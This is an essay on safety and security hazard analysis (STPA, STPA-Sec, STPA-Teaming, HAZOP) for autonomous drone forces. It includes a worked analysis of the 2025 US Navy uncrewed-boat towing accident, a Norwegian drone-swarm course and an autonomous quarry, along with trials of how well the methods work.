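A simulator can easily misrepresent radio links by treating message losses as independent. If it drops each message with a probability of 5 per cent, the chance that a drone loses ten given messages in a row is about one in ten trillion, so the simulated force will almost never use its lost-link behaviour. In hills, a drone that flies behind a ridge loses every message until it comes out again, and its neighbours may follow it. Engineers can record the gaps on real flights and replay them in the simulator with little effort. Gaps caused by an enemy's jammer are harder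 to record in peacetime, and the enemy can change them.

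## Hazard analysis of control interactions: the method and a worked case

A simulation needs a working model of every machine in the force, which engineers rarely have while still choosing a design. Hazard analysis can start earlier, with a sketch and a few people who know the equipment. Most established methods are more than fifty years old and are designed to find parts that could break.

### Looking for broken parts

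In failure modes and effects analysis, the analyst writes down how each component of a design could fail, what would follow and how likely that is. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If a fire needs both a fuel leak and a spark, with chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 on a given flight, the tree gives a chance of 1 in 100,000.

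That multiplication is correct only if the leak and the spark are independent. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) notes that such methods also assume that a part behaves the same on its own as in the whole, that there are no feedback loops, and that the analyst can examine interactions two at a time. These assumptions suited older electromechanical machines but can mislead with newer ones. The maker of an airliner's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The battery fault also shut down the unit that powered the valves meant to keep smoke out of the cabin.

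A battery failed in that case, but in other accidents every part does what its specification requires. Leveson and Thomas describe a Navy pilot who was ordered to aim at the aircraft ahead and fire a dummy missile as a test. Apparently nobody knew that the software could substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position.

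NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed for a similar reason. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, as engineers expected, and sensors in the legs registered the vibration as a touchdown. The software was designed to shut down the engines on touchdown, so it shut them down 40 metres above the surface. Nobody had written a requirement to ignore the false signals. According to *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), the safety assessment relied on failure-based methods and overlooked the missing requirement. Even if software needs three sensors to agree, one vibration can trigger all three while they are working properly. A calculation based only on sensor failures would miss this. If each sensor fails independently once in a thousand landings, it would put the chance of all three failing together at one in a billion.

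Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls these "component interaction accidents" in *An STPA Primer* (2013). Making parts more reliable does not prevent them, because perfectly reliable software can do the same dangerous thing every time. An analyst can add a mistaken command or a misleading signal to a fault tree, but has to think of it first, and a list of parts that might break helps little.

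### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative is an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as keeping a system's behaviour within limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. An accident happens when the people and machines responsible for a limit do not enforce it, whether or not anything has broken.

The basic unit of the model is a control loop, in which a controller (a person, a computer or an organisation) sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses its commands using a procedure called the control algorithm and a picture of the current situation called the process model. Many accidents begin when the process model is wrong. In the force of four, for example, false satellite signals gave the command software the wrong position for the target.

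Control loops form a hierarchy called the control structure. For example, a commander controls the command software, which controls a vehicle's computer, which controls its engine. On a diagram, arrows pointing down are commands and arrows pointing up are feedback. A downward arrow means only that the controller can send the command, and the receiver might not carry it out.

STPA, the hazard analysis based on this model, has four steps.

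1. Name the losses that the people with a stake in the system will not accept, and the hazards that lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that causes a loss in the worst surroundings.
2. Draw the control structure.
3. Go through the commands and find the situations in which each would lead to a hazard. These are the unsafe control actions.
4. Work out how each unsafe control action could come about, and how a safe command could go wrong on its way to the process.

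A command can be unsafe because a controller withholds it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or too short a time. Leveson and Thomas state that no other category is possible. An analysis can still be incomplete, because the analyst has to think of the right situations.

### The towing accident of June 2025

On 23 June 2025, support boats were towing uncrewed boats out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a US Navy test. At about 3:28 p.m., one of the uncrewed boats accelerated past its towboat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. A Navy spokesperson attributed this to "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Navy did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault had produced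 the command.

Most of the public detail comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The blog Isegoria reproduces the passage in *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled...* (2026). Manson identifies the boat as a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC) with autonomy software from the defence firm L3Harris. The GARC is about five metres long and is built by BlackSea Technologies.

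For the tow, the boat's engine was in neutral and its autonomous mode was off. A safety lock was meant to keep that mode off until the boat was far out to sea. An operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that released the lock. In autonomous mode, the boat had to stay 80 metres from all other objects. It sped away with the tow line still attached, repeatedly accelerated and slowed down, and began crossing back and forth in front of the towboat. The captain had no way to take control of it.

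After the towboat capsized, the uncrewed boat turned back and sped toward it, and Manson says the reason remains unclear. The captain of a second towboat steered between the uncrewed boat and the man in the water, and a third towboat picked the man up. He escaped serious injury. Three minutes had passed since the uncrewed boat first moved.

Manson calls the release a "fat-finger mistake", and L3Harris said in a statement that the operator did not work for the company. In August 2025, David Jeans of Reuters reported a broader explanation from a person with direct knowledge, who blamed both this accident and a July collision between two drone boats on a combination of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the onboard systems and external autonomy software. Manson's account does not require anything to have broken, but if the Reuters source is right, some part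 of the software may have.

Neither version explains every step. Releasing a lock only permits autonomous mode, so something else had to select that mode and put the engine in gear. Manson writes only that the mode had "somehow turned on". A request for autonomous mode may already have been waiting, so that the boat started as soon as the lock was released, or a second message may have started it afterwards. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026) does not resolve the question, because it summarises the earlier press reports.

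### Losses, hazards and who controlled what

The Navy's investigation does not appear to be public, so an STPA of the accident has to combine these accounts with assumptions. For the first step, the losses might be:

- L1: death or injury
- L2: damage to a boat or the harbour
- L3: failure to complete the test
- L4: a leak of sensitive information

The hazards that lead to them might be:

- H1: an uncrewed boat moves under its own power while attached to another vessel (L1, L2, L3)
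- H2: an uncrewed boat comes within a set distance of a person, vessel or structure that it should avoid (L1, L2, L3)
- H3: an uncrewed boat is under power and nobody who can see the danger can stop it (L1, L2, L3)
- H4: an outsider can read the boat's messages or stored data (L4)

"The operator presses the wrong button" does not belong on this list because it is a cause, not a state of the whole system. An analyst who started there would probably improve the button and might never ask why the captain could not stop the boat.

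In the control structure, test managers direct the operator and the captains. The operator controls the lock, and the autonomy software controls the boat's engine and steering. The captain controls only the towboat.

| Controller | Commands available | Feedback available |
|---|---|---|
| Test managers | When to tow the boats and when to enable autonomy | Reports from the operator and captains (assumed) |
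| Operator on the dock | Release of the remote safety lock | Not public; perhaps a screen showing the boat's position and mode |
| Autonomy software | Engine and steering, once in autonomous mode | Positions of nearby objects, but apparently no sign that a line was attached |
| Towboat captain | The towboat's own engine and steering | What he could see and feel, but no prominent display of the boat's mode |

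The operator's message, the 80-metre rule and the captain's lack of control are reported facts. Most of the feedback column is inference.

Leveson and Thomas note that a drawing of the control structure can by itself expose serious flaws, such as a controller without the feedback it needs, or feedback that goes to somebody who cannot act on it. Both flaws seem to have been present in the harbour. The captain was best placed to see what was happening, but he could not command the boat. The operator could release the lock remotely, and apparently nothing in the system checked whether the boat was still under tow.

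The structure also spans several organisations. One company built the boat, another wrote its autonomy software, and the Navy ran the test. The dock operator did not work for L3Harris. Each organisation could reasonably have thought another was responsible for the tow.

The control structure omits the tow line, which carried no commands or feedback but let the uncrewed boat pull the towboat over. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not usually show purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are. The analyst has to account for the line in the hazards, as H1 does.

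### When each command is unsafe

The third step is to identify the situation in which each command would lead to a hazard. The table lists these situations. It includes "Stop the engine" because H3 requires that command, even though nobody near the boat could give it.

| Command | Unsafe if withheld when | Unsafe if given when | Unsafe timing | Unsafe duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the lock (operator) | The boat is free and drifting towards a vessel | The boat is under tow | The crew has cast off the line but is still close by | Does not apply to a single message |
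| Run the engine (autonomy software) | The boat is free and drifting towards a vessel | The boat is under tow | The engine starts before the towboat has moved clear | The engine keeps running after the towboat capsizes |
| Stop the engine (nobody nearby) | The boat is dragging its towboat | The boat is crossing the path of a ship | The order comes after the towboat has capsized | The engine restarts while somebody is in the water |

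The accident involved at least four of these unsafe control actions. The operator released the lock during the tow, the software ran the engine during the tow, the engine kept running after the capsize, and nobody stopped it. Better operator training would address only the release of the lock.

Leveson and Thomas do not allow an analyst to delete the engine's row just because the lock already prevents the engine from starting. STPA considers the worst case, in which a safeguard may not work. In the harbour, the mistaken message switched the safeguard off.

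The 80-metre rule is sensible at sea, but a boat under tow cannot comply with it. The length of the line is not public, but if it was 20 metres, every position the boat could reach was at least 60 metres too close to the towboat. Docks and moored boats would also have been inside the limit. Software that can find no position that satisfies the rule might keep accelerating, or swing away from one obstacle towards another. This would fit much of the movement Manson describes, but only the boat's logs could confirm it.

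### How the release could come about

The fourth step looks for causes in four places. For the release of a lock during a tow, they might include the following.

- **The controller's decision.** The operator presses the wrong control, or selects the wrong boat from a list.
- **The feedback.** The operator's screen shows the boat as ready for autonomy because nothing on board detects the tow line.
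- **The path of the command.** The operator means to release a boat at sea, but the message reaches the one under tow. Alternatively, the boat's software mistakes a different message for a release.
- **The process that receives the command.** The lock opens as designed, but an old request for autonomous mode is still waiting and takes effect at once.

Manson's account supports operator error as the cause. The communication breakdowns that the Reuters source described could have occurred in the feedback or in the command path. STPA does not require the analyst to choose among these causes, since any of them could produce the next accident even if it played no part in this one.

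The scenarios also show what feedback the design should have provided. The software and the operator needed a signal indicating whether a line was attached. The captain needed to know the boat's mode, and the operator needed confirmation of which boat had accepted the message. After the capsize, the software needed a signal that a person was in the water.

Thomas's newer version of this step gives each of the four kinds of cause a fixed template. In his experience it often catches flaws that nobody had noticed, but it has more rules and takes longer to teach. Both versions take a lot of work. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) write in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a system with five components and 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. They use language models to draft the entries, which an engineer then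 reviews, removing any that do not apply.

### Design constraints and the actual fixes

The analyst turns each unsafe control action into a constraint by reversing it. For example, if it is dangerous for the engine to run during a tow, the design must prevent the engine from running then. Manson reports two changes to the boats: a physical button that blocks accidental commands and a more prominent display of the current mode.

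| Constraint from the analysis | Reported fix |
|---|---|
| No message may start the engine while a tow line is attached | The physical button, if the crew uses it correctly |
| People near the boat must be able to see its mode | The prominent display |
| Somebody who can see the danger must be able to stop the engine within seconds | None |
| The autonomy software must detect a tow and must not try to keep 80 metres from the towboat | None |
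| Opening the lock must cancel any earlier request for autonomous mode | None |
| The operator must confirm which boat a release is for, and where it is | None |
| The engine must stop if somebody nearby falls into the water | None |

The Navy also announced additional safety procedures that may cover some of the gaps, but it did not describe them. Rival companies were to start sharing safety lessons, according to Manson.

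The button's value depends on who presses it and when. If a crew member has to enable autonomy from alongside, the boat can start moving with a person next to it. A safer sequence would require both the button and a remote release, which the operator would send after the towboat had withdrawn. A captain whose tow has already started to move can't reach the button, because he is on a different boat. He would need a remote stop or a quick way to drop the line.

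Every new safeguard needs the same analysis, because it can also cause accidents. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner whose software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, until the wheels showed that it was on the ground. On a very wet runway, the wheels skimmed over the water, so the software kept the reversers locked and the aircraft ran off the end. Likewise, a sensor that wrongly reported a tow line could leave a drone boat without power in front of a ship.

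An analyst who already knows how an accident happened can find its causes much more easily. The towing case therefore illustrates the method but is weak evidence that STPA would have prevented the accident. Trials in which the analysts do not know the outcome are a better test.

The boats' role has also changed since then. Manson writes that the people behind Replicator, the Pentagon drone programme that ran the test, were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. A year later the Navy confirmed the GARC's first live-fire training exercise (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). An analysis of the towed boat would now need a row for the command to fire, and a mistaken change of mode could have much worse results.

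### The same analysis with an adversary

STPA-Sec extends the method to deliberate attacks. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) propose that security analysts focus less on threats and more on the vulnerable states that threats exploit. A boat that will accept a release while under tow is in a vulnerable state, regardless of who sends the message. Leveson's slides for *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity* define "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same way and count intentional losses together with accidental ones.

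The first three steps therefore stay the same. In the fourth, the analyst also asks how an adversary could bring about each cause. Leveson and Thomas suggest asking whether somebody could inject, spoof, alter, intercept or read each command and piece of feedback.

One practical reason to start with unacceptable losses is that the list of them is short, while the list of possible attackers is long and keeps changing. A team that starts with the most capable enemy may spend its budget on resisting a powerful jammer and miss a badly designed unlock message that an amateur could imitate.

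If somebody on the shore forges the release message, the boat is still on the same line behind the same captain, so the forgery belongs in the same cell of the table as the operator's mistake. An adversary could instead falsify the boat's reported position, so that the operator believes the boat is far out to sea and releases the lock on purpose.

The next table compares four defences. The interlock is a device on the boat that keeps the engine off while a line is attached. We assume the button is set to block autonomy during the tow.

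| Cause of the release | Confirmation screen | Signed messages | Physical button | Tow-line interlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator presses the wrong control | Often helps | No help | Helps | Helps |
| An outsider forges the message | No help | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| A false position misleads the operator | No help | No help if the attack is on the satellite signal | Helps | Helps |
| An intruder controls the operator's console | No help | No help if the console holds the key | Helps | Helps |
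| An intruder has changed the boat's software | No help | No help | Helps only if it works without the software | Helps only if it works without the software |

A safety engineer working alone might add the confirmation screen, and a security engineer might add signatures, but each would leave the other's problem unsolved. The button and the interlock deal with the vulnerable state, so they work against both mistakes and attacks. The last row depends on how the button stops the engine, which is not public. A button that physically breaks the engine circuit would still work if the boat's software were hostile, but one that only signals the software might not.

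Safety and security measures can also conflict. Leveson and Thomas recount how a rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled on a ferry, the devices detected the ferry's motion and, as designed, disabled the cars. The cars could not drive off, and the ferry system stopped until tow trucks arrived.

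The remote stop that the captain needed raises a similar problem. If every towboat carries a transmitter that can halt a drone boat, an enemy who captures or copies a transmitter may be able to halt the whole fleet. In STPA-Sec, a stop given during combat is another unsafe control action. The designer could let the transmitter work only at short range, or only while a line is attached.

### Attacker capability and secrecy

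One objection to STPA-Sec is that it neglects what attackers can do. The analysis shows that a forged release would be dangerous, but not whether forging one takes a cheap radio or a stolen cryptographic key. An engineer with 320 scenarios and money to fix 30 needs to know this to choose among them. The rival method of hazard analysis described in *SAFE and Secure* includes an explicit model of the adversary and combines it with the categories of faults and errors that safety engineers already use.

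Supporters can reply that STPA-Sec does consider attackers, but only after the earlier steps have narrowed the search. Estimates of an enemy's ability are also uncertain and go out of date, whereas an interlock on the tow line works even against attackers nobody has predicted. Leveson and Thomas let stakeholders rank the losses, so that scenarios leading to deaths can take priority over those that only delay a test.

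The reply is convincing when a constraint is cheap, as the interlock probably is. It is weaker when two expensive defences protect against equally serious losses. A navy that can afford jam-resistant radios or tamper-proof computers, but not both, has to judge which attack its enemy is more likely to carry out successfully. A ranking of losses does not include that likelihood, so the engineers would have to add an estimate of the attacker's capability.

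Confidentiality is harder for the method to handle, because STPA looks for commands that lead to hazards and eavesdropping alone changes no commands. Leveson and Thomas do include the loss of sensitive information in their examples of losses, and they tell analysts to ask who could intercept or read each message. Leveson (2020) also argues, in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, that security has focused too narrowly on protecting information and keeping intruders out.

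Some leaks do fit the method. The boat's reports of its own position can be treated as a command to transmit, which is unsafe when an enemy is listening and radio silence would protect the boat. L4 and H4 lead to an ordinary unsafe control action, and the constraint is that the boat must then stay silent.

Stored secrets are harder to analyse this way. An enemy could tow away an abandoned boat and copy the keys from its memory without any controller having sent a wrong command. An analyst could add a command to erase the keys and record that withholding it after capture is unsafe. But the control structure does not show that the keys are there or that somebody could extract them, so the analyst has to know this already. A conventional inventory of what each boat stores, and who could read it, finds the problem more directly.

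## Hazard analysis for teams, and trials of how well it works

The table of unsafe commands for the towed boat covers one command at a time. When several controllers act on the same situation, a command that is safe alone can be dangerous in combination with another. Two aircraft that approach head-on at the same height will miss each other if only one climbs, but they may still collide if both climb. An analyst who considers each aircraft separately will conclude that climbing is safe for both. Airliners' collision-avoidance computers exchange messages so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

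### How the combinations multiply

Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, list the combinations of commands that a team of two controllers can give or withhold. If each controller can give or withhold each of two commands, there are 2⁴, or 16, combinations, and any of them could be dangerous in some situation. They add eight timing cases, such as one controller starting its command before the other has finished.

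For *c* controllers that can each give *m* commands, there are 2^(*cm*) combinations of given and withheld commands. Ordinary STPA needs only four entries per command.

| Controllers | Commands each | Entries in ordinary STPA | Combinations of given and withheld commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 36 | 512 |
| 4 | 5 | 80 | 1,048,576 |
| 10 | 5 | 200 | About 10¹⁵ |

An analyst who spent one minute on each of a million combinations would need about two years, working without a break. Most of the combinations are harmless or impossible, but someone has to work out which ones are.

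### STPA-Teaming

Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, a 2024 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), extends STPA to teams. In the extension, called STPA-Teaming, the analyst first describes the team along seven dimensions:

- whether the controllers are people, machines or both
- whether one supervises the others
- who can reach whom
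- how they exchange information
- whether their roles are fixed
- whether engineers designed them to work together
- whether they cooperate or compete

Some of these can change during a mission. Drones may coordinate by sending messages or by watching one another, but when jamming blocks the messages and fog blocks the view, each can only predict what the others will do. Whether engineers designed the team's members together matters most in a system of systems, where a drone and an artillery unit may first interact in the field.

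The analyst then looks for nine kinds of teamwork, which Kopeikin calls collaborative control dynamics. The table adds an example of how each could go wrong in a drone force.

| Dynamic | What the controllers do | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral coordination | Arrange their actions directly with each other | Two drones agree to swap heights, but only one receives the final message |
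| Cognitive alignment | Keep their pictures of the situation consistent | The commander believes a vehicle is waiting, but its software has permission to move |
| Mutually closing control loops | Supply feedback or actions that others need | A drone turns its camera away while a vehicle still relies on the images |
| Shared authority | Command the same machine or process | Two operators send one drone to different places |
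| Transfer of authority | Hand control to one another | One operator lets go before the other has taken over |
| Dynamic authority | Gain or lose permission to do things | A vehicle acts on a permission to fire that the commander has withdrawn |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Change who supervises whom | After a leader is lost, two drones both act as leader |
| Dynamic membership | Join or leave the team | A search task stays assigned to a drone that has gone home |
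| Dynamic connectivity | Gain or lose links | An order from before a break in contact arrives after the situation has changed |

Kopeikin and colleagues used this scheme to classify 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature. On average, systems not yet in service had more of the nine dynamics than systems already in use. The sample was not representative, but it suggests that designers are moving towards the kind of teamwork that ordinary STPA covers least well. There is also little operating experience to learn from. In 2023, the three researchers wrote that none of the aviation concepts for such teamwork, including swarms and teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, had entered service.

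The search for unsafe combinations covers gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches of authority. For example, a pilot and an uncrewed wingman may both be able to watch for missiles and attack a target. A gap occurs if each leaves the watching to the other. An overlap occurs if both attack the same target and one flies into the other's blast. A transfer goes wrong if the pilot hands over the watch before the wingman's sensor is ready. A mismatch could occur if the wingman begins an attack that needs a clear path while the pilot is crossing that path.

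Kopeikin's algorithm keeps the search manageable through abstraction. The analyst groups similar combinations before looking at the details, and software can do part of the work. In a simplified version with four controllers that share the same five commands, the analyst first records only whether nobody, one controller or several controllers give each command. That leaves 3⁵, or 243, groups instead of about a million combinations. Gaps appear under "nobody" and overlaps under "several", and the analyst expands only the groups that could be dangerous. The method saves the most work when the controllers are interchangeable. If only the pilot is allowed to fire, a group in which one controller fires contains both permitted and forbidden cases, so the analyst has to split it.

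The last step is to find out how each unsafe combination could arise. In an example from Kopeikin's group, software proposes plans for a fleet of drones, and the operator approves a plan too late, when it no longer serves the mission. One possible cause is that the software revises its plan so often that the operator is always reviewing a new one. If a review takes 40 seconds and a new plan arrives every 30, the operator never finishes a review before the plan changes. Faster reviews would help, as would having the software keep each plan unchanged for a minute.

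Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on a realistic case, a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the method's extra steps, because a skilled analyst who takes a second look at a system will probably find something new with any method.

Robertson's 2019 thesis, *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming*, applied STPA to an uncrewed wingman that the US Air Force Research Laboratory hoped to develop. Robertson objected that earlier analyses of autonomous aircraft had concentrated on component failures, and valued STPA because engineers can trace its requirements to specific hazards and losses. The thesis also considered secrecy, because an enemy who obtained the team's images or messages could defeat the mission and prepare a counterattack. STPA-Teaming,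 which was not yet available to Robertson, adds a systematic search of what the pilot and the wingman do together.

### Unclear authority on a drone course

In STPA-Coordination, an older extension, the analyst checks nine elements that a group needs to coordinate safely, including authority, communication, feedback, predictability and common understanding. The analyst asks how a weakness in each element could lead to an unsafe control action. For example, an order could go wrong if the recipient doubts the sender's authority.

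Stensrud, Valaker and two colleagues, all at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, used the method on a course for operators of Valkyrie, a Norwegian drone swarm (*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, 2026). The course lasted five days, with a day and a half in the classroom, a day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Trainees managed up to three drones and alternated between two roles. The mission operator assigned tasks and studied the drones' sensor data, while the vehicle operator handled launches, landings and batteries.

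The analysis focused on two sessions held on 1 February 2024, just before the examination. Strong gusts interrupted one, and the trainees completed the other in poor visibility under low cloud. The researchers worked from voice recordings, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings.

Trainees sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, especially when swapping roles, and this delayed some tasks. Spoken alerts such as "new detection" worked, but with several drones in the air there were sometimes too many, and operators missed information or reacted late. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when a link failed or a battery ran low, but operators were unsure which sensor a drone would prioritise and whether it would continue a task.

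That uncertainty can be dangerous even if the drone's behaviour is correct. An operator who expects a drone to drop its task may send a second drone to take over, and the two then search the same ground at the same height. The hazards in the study often involved several elements, so fixing one may not be enough. For instance, reducing the number of alerts would not help a trainee work out whose instruction takes priority.

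Stensrud and colleagues recommend that the control screen show the status of each task and who has authority over it. They also want training against adversaries who change their behaviour, and stronger fail-safe software. The simulator is a cheap way to rehearse such situations, but they warn that it lacks the time pressure and emotional stress of real flying, so habits learned there may not carry over.

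The study is useful because, unlike most hazard analyses of swarms, it deals with real operators and real drones. But observers had already noticed the coordination problems that prompted the analysis. The study therefore shows that the method can organise known problems and suggest remedies, which is easier than predicting new ones. Stensrud and colleagues also conclude that the resulting measures directly improved clarity of authority and predictability, but they report no before-and-after measurements.

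### Guide words and an automated quarry

A hazard-and-operability study (HAZOP) is an older method developed for chemical plants. A team combines features of the process, such as pressure, with guide words, such as "more" or "less", and asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. For example, "more pressure" leads the team to discuss a tank that might burst.

In *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat adapted the method to machines that depend on one another's messages. They applied it to a Volvo project in which battery-powered autonomous haulers carry rock around a quarry. People drive the wheel loader and excavator, and a central server assigns missions to the haulers. These are some entries from their worksheets.

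| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible consequence | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | The position of the loader or crusher arrives late | Somebody manipulates the link, or the satellite signal is lost | A hauler comes too close to another machine | Install roadside radio devices |
| More | The server receives the same message twice | A hauler keeps repeating it | A hauler comes too close to a machine or person | Give some messages priority |
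| Incorrect | A hauler receives the wrong mission or path | Somebody gives a wrong command and the system does not catch it | The hauler enters an area where people are working | Use an efficient network protocol |
| Incorrect | A hauler miscalculates its own position | A sensor, controller or communication link fails | The hauler cannot avoid an obstacle in time | Compare with laser and inertial sensors |

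The remedy in the last row would also help against the false satellite signals that misled the drone in the force of four. The third remedy is less convincing, because an efficient network would deliver a wrong command just as well as a right one. The guide word helped the team find a real hazard, but they still had to use their judgement to choose a remedy. A better remedy might be for the server to reject any path that enters an occupied area.

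The method suits a small drone force because it is quick to learn and begins with a list of messages, which the engineers need anyway. Applying nine guide words to each of the seven links in the force of four would give a team 63 questions to discuss. Ul Muram and colleagues then used fault trees to trace how the causes of a hazard could combine.

In a related process called SafeSoS, analysts first describe the whole site, then the links between machines, and then each machine. Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat apply guide words to this description in *Controlling interactions with other systems*. They note that "more" can also refer to a change in the number of machines, which gives the team a reason to ask what happens when a hauler joins during the working day, or when an ally's drones join during an operation.

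Čaušević's *A Risk and Threat Assessment Approaches Overview in Autonomous Systems of Systems* describes how other researchers have added guide words for attacks. Every Swedish company that Čaušević's department met wanted to handle safety and security in one process but lacked suitable standards. Čaušević also cites a 1999 warning that merging the two kinds of analysis could involve compromises that leave some hazards and threats undetected. A force might therefore do better if its safety and security specialists worked on the same list of messages but kept their own techniques.

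### STPA in the same quarry

Volvo engineers and academic colleagues also tried STPA at the quarry. Their trial is a useful check because they did not develop the method. In *Can STPA be used for a System-of-Systems?*, Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat (2018) reported "certain inadequacies" in STPA. Their later paper explains these inadequacies with an example of a person taking over a hauler by remote control.

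1. The person asks the fleet-control server for the hauler.
2. The server accepts and tells the hauler to obey the remote control.
3. The person drives the hauler, for example to a repair shop.
4. The person gives it back, and the server tells the hauler to obey the server again.

In a first brainstorming session, the team identified 15 unsafe control actions. For example, if the server sent its approval by mistake, the hauler could keep moving with nobody in control. In *A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems*, Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat say that STPA produced a broader list of critical situations than methods that look for failures. But they argue that STPA examines one command at a time, so it cannot find situations that depend on a combination of commands, a cascade or a change of state.

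A careful analyst could find such a case with STPA, so "cannot" is too strong. STPA's developers tell analysts to consider causes such as conflicting commands and missing messages between controllers. But the basic method does not make the analyst work through the combinations, and it is easy to miss one.

Baumgart's team add a check with a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between circles that represent states. Simulating it shows whether the machines could hold conflicting information about the system's state. For example, the server might record that the hauler has been handed over while the hauler, having missed the message, still waits for the server. Neither machine has given a dangerous command, but nobody is controlling the hauler. STPA-Teaming is used to look for the same kind of failed transfer. A Petri net can also simulate delays, but somebody has to model each machine's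 states first.

STPA has also been useful in a mine. *Assessing an automated mining operation with STPA*, a Finnish study, proposed a clearer display of each machine's operating mode, much as the Navy did after the harbour accident. It also proposed giving people a better view of the site, so that they do not approach a drill rig that is working automatically. The researchers valued the method mainly for the discussions it prompted early in the design.

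### The aviation authorities' evaluation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a larger trial with its European and Brazilian counterparts, the United Nations aviation agency ICAO and NASA. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) report the results in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*. John Thomas co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, and John Van Houdt was one of the FAA sponsors, so neither author was a neutral outsider.

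About 20 experts took part, more than 80 per cent of whom had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. They learned STPA in meetings and workshops, then applied it to real systems that industry teams had already assessed by standard methods. They did not find out which safety problems had appeared in service until they had finished. The industry teams had not known about these problems either.

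The participants found real flaws that the industry teams had overlooked in design, requirements, operation and the interaction between people and machines. They judged STPA better at exposing assumptions about software and human behaviour and recommended adding it to safety assessments. Most also believed it would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice. An automatic system on that airliner repeatedly pushed the nose down before two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

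The result is stronger evidence for STPA than the analysis of the harbour accident is, because the organisers hid the known problems until the end. The opinion about the 737 MAX is weaker evidence, because the participants already knew what had gone wrong.

The comparison has other limits. The organisers compared the participants' results with existing assessments. No second group spent the same time on the systems using standard methods, so some of the new discoveries may have come from a fresh look at the systems rather than from STPA. The main findings do not include the share of hidden problems that STPA caught, or how many of its warnings were false. They are the participants' views, and the agencies did not adopt official positions. The trial did not cover a complete aircraft certification, which would have tested whether the method remains practical at full scale.

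Thomas and Van Houdt stress that an STPA team usually needs a facilitator with years of experience, and that success is limited without proper training. Any difficult technique needs skilled users, but this requirement makes it easy to blame an unsuccessful trial on the users, much as the inventor of zero trust blames every breach on faulty application. The requirement is also a practical problem for buyers, since the FAA itself did not have enough staff with the necessary experience.

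The participants pointed out that a company using a better method may discover new hazards, and that telling the regulator about them could delay approval. This incentive problem applies to military suppliers too. An armed force that wants the complete list should probably require the analysis in the contract and make sure that a supplier does not lose the work by being thorough.

NASA researchers Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that ensuring the safety of new kinds of teamwork between people and machines requires relevant, reproducible research. In one such test for hazard analysis, several teams would analyse the same unfamiliar design for the same number of hours using different methods, and researchers would then count the hidden flaws each team found and the false warnings it raised.

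### Too many results and too much judgement

Leveson and Thomas write that engineers can use STPA to analyse very complex systems and discover "unknown unknowns" early in development. One objection is that STPA gives engineers more results than they can use. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) offers a way to rank them and cites earlier proposals for handling so many results.

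Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, replies that analysts should begin with a few broad scenarios and add detail only where they have not found a solution. If an interlock physically keeps a boat's engine off during a tow, the team has to examine the interlock but does not need to list forty ways a start message could go astray. This approach also helps with a fleet of identical drones, because the team can analyse one drone and then concentrate on how the drones interact. It helps less with a fleet of forty members from fifteen makers.

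A team that ranks entries separately may put two harmless-looking commands at the bottom of the list and never consider whether they are dangerous together. It would be safer to search for dangerous combinations before discarding any entries.

Results also depend on who does the analysis. Baumgart's team decided that a late request for remote control of a hauler was not hazardous and would at worst frustrate the operator. That is true when the operator wants to take the hauler to a repair shop. If the operator needs control to stop the hauler from hitting somebody, a late request could be fatal, unless the site has another way to stop it. Another team might have classified the same late request as hazardous.

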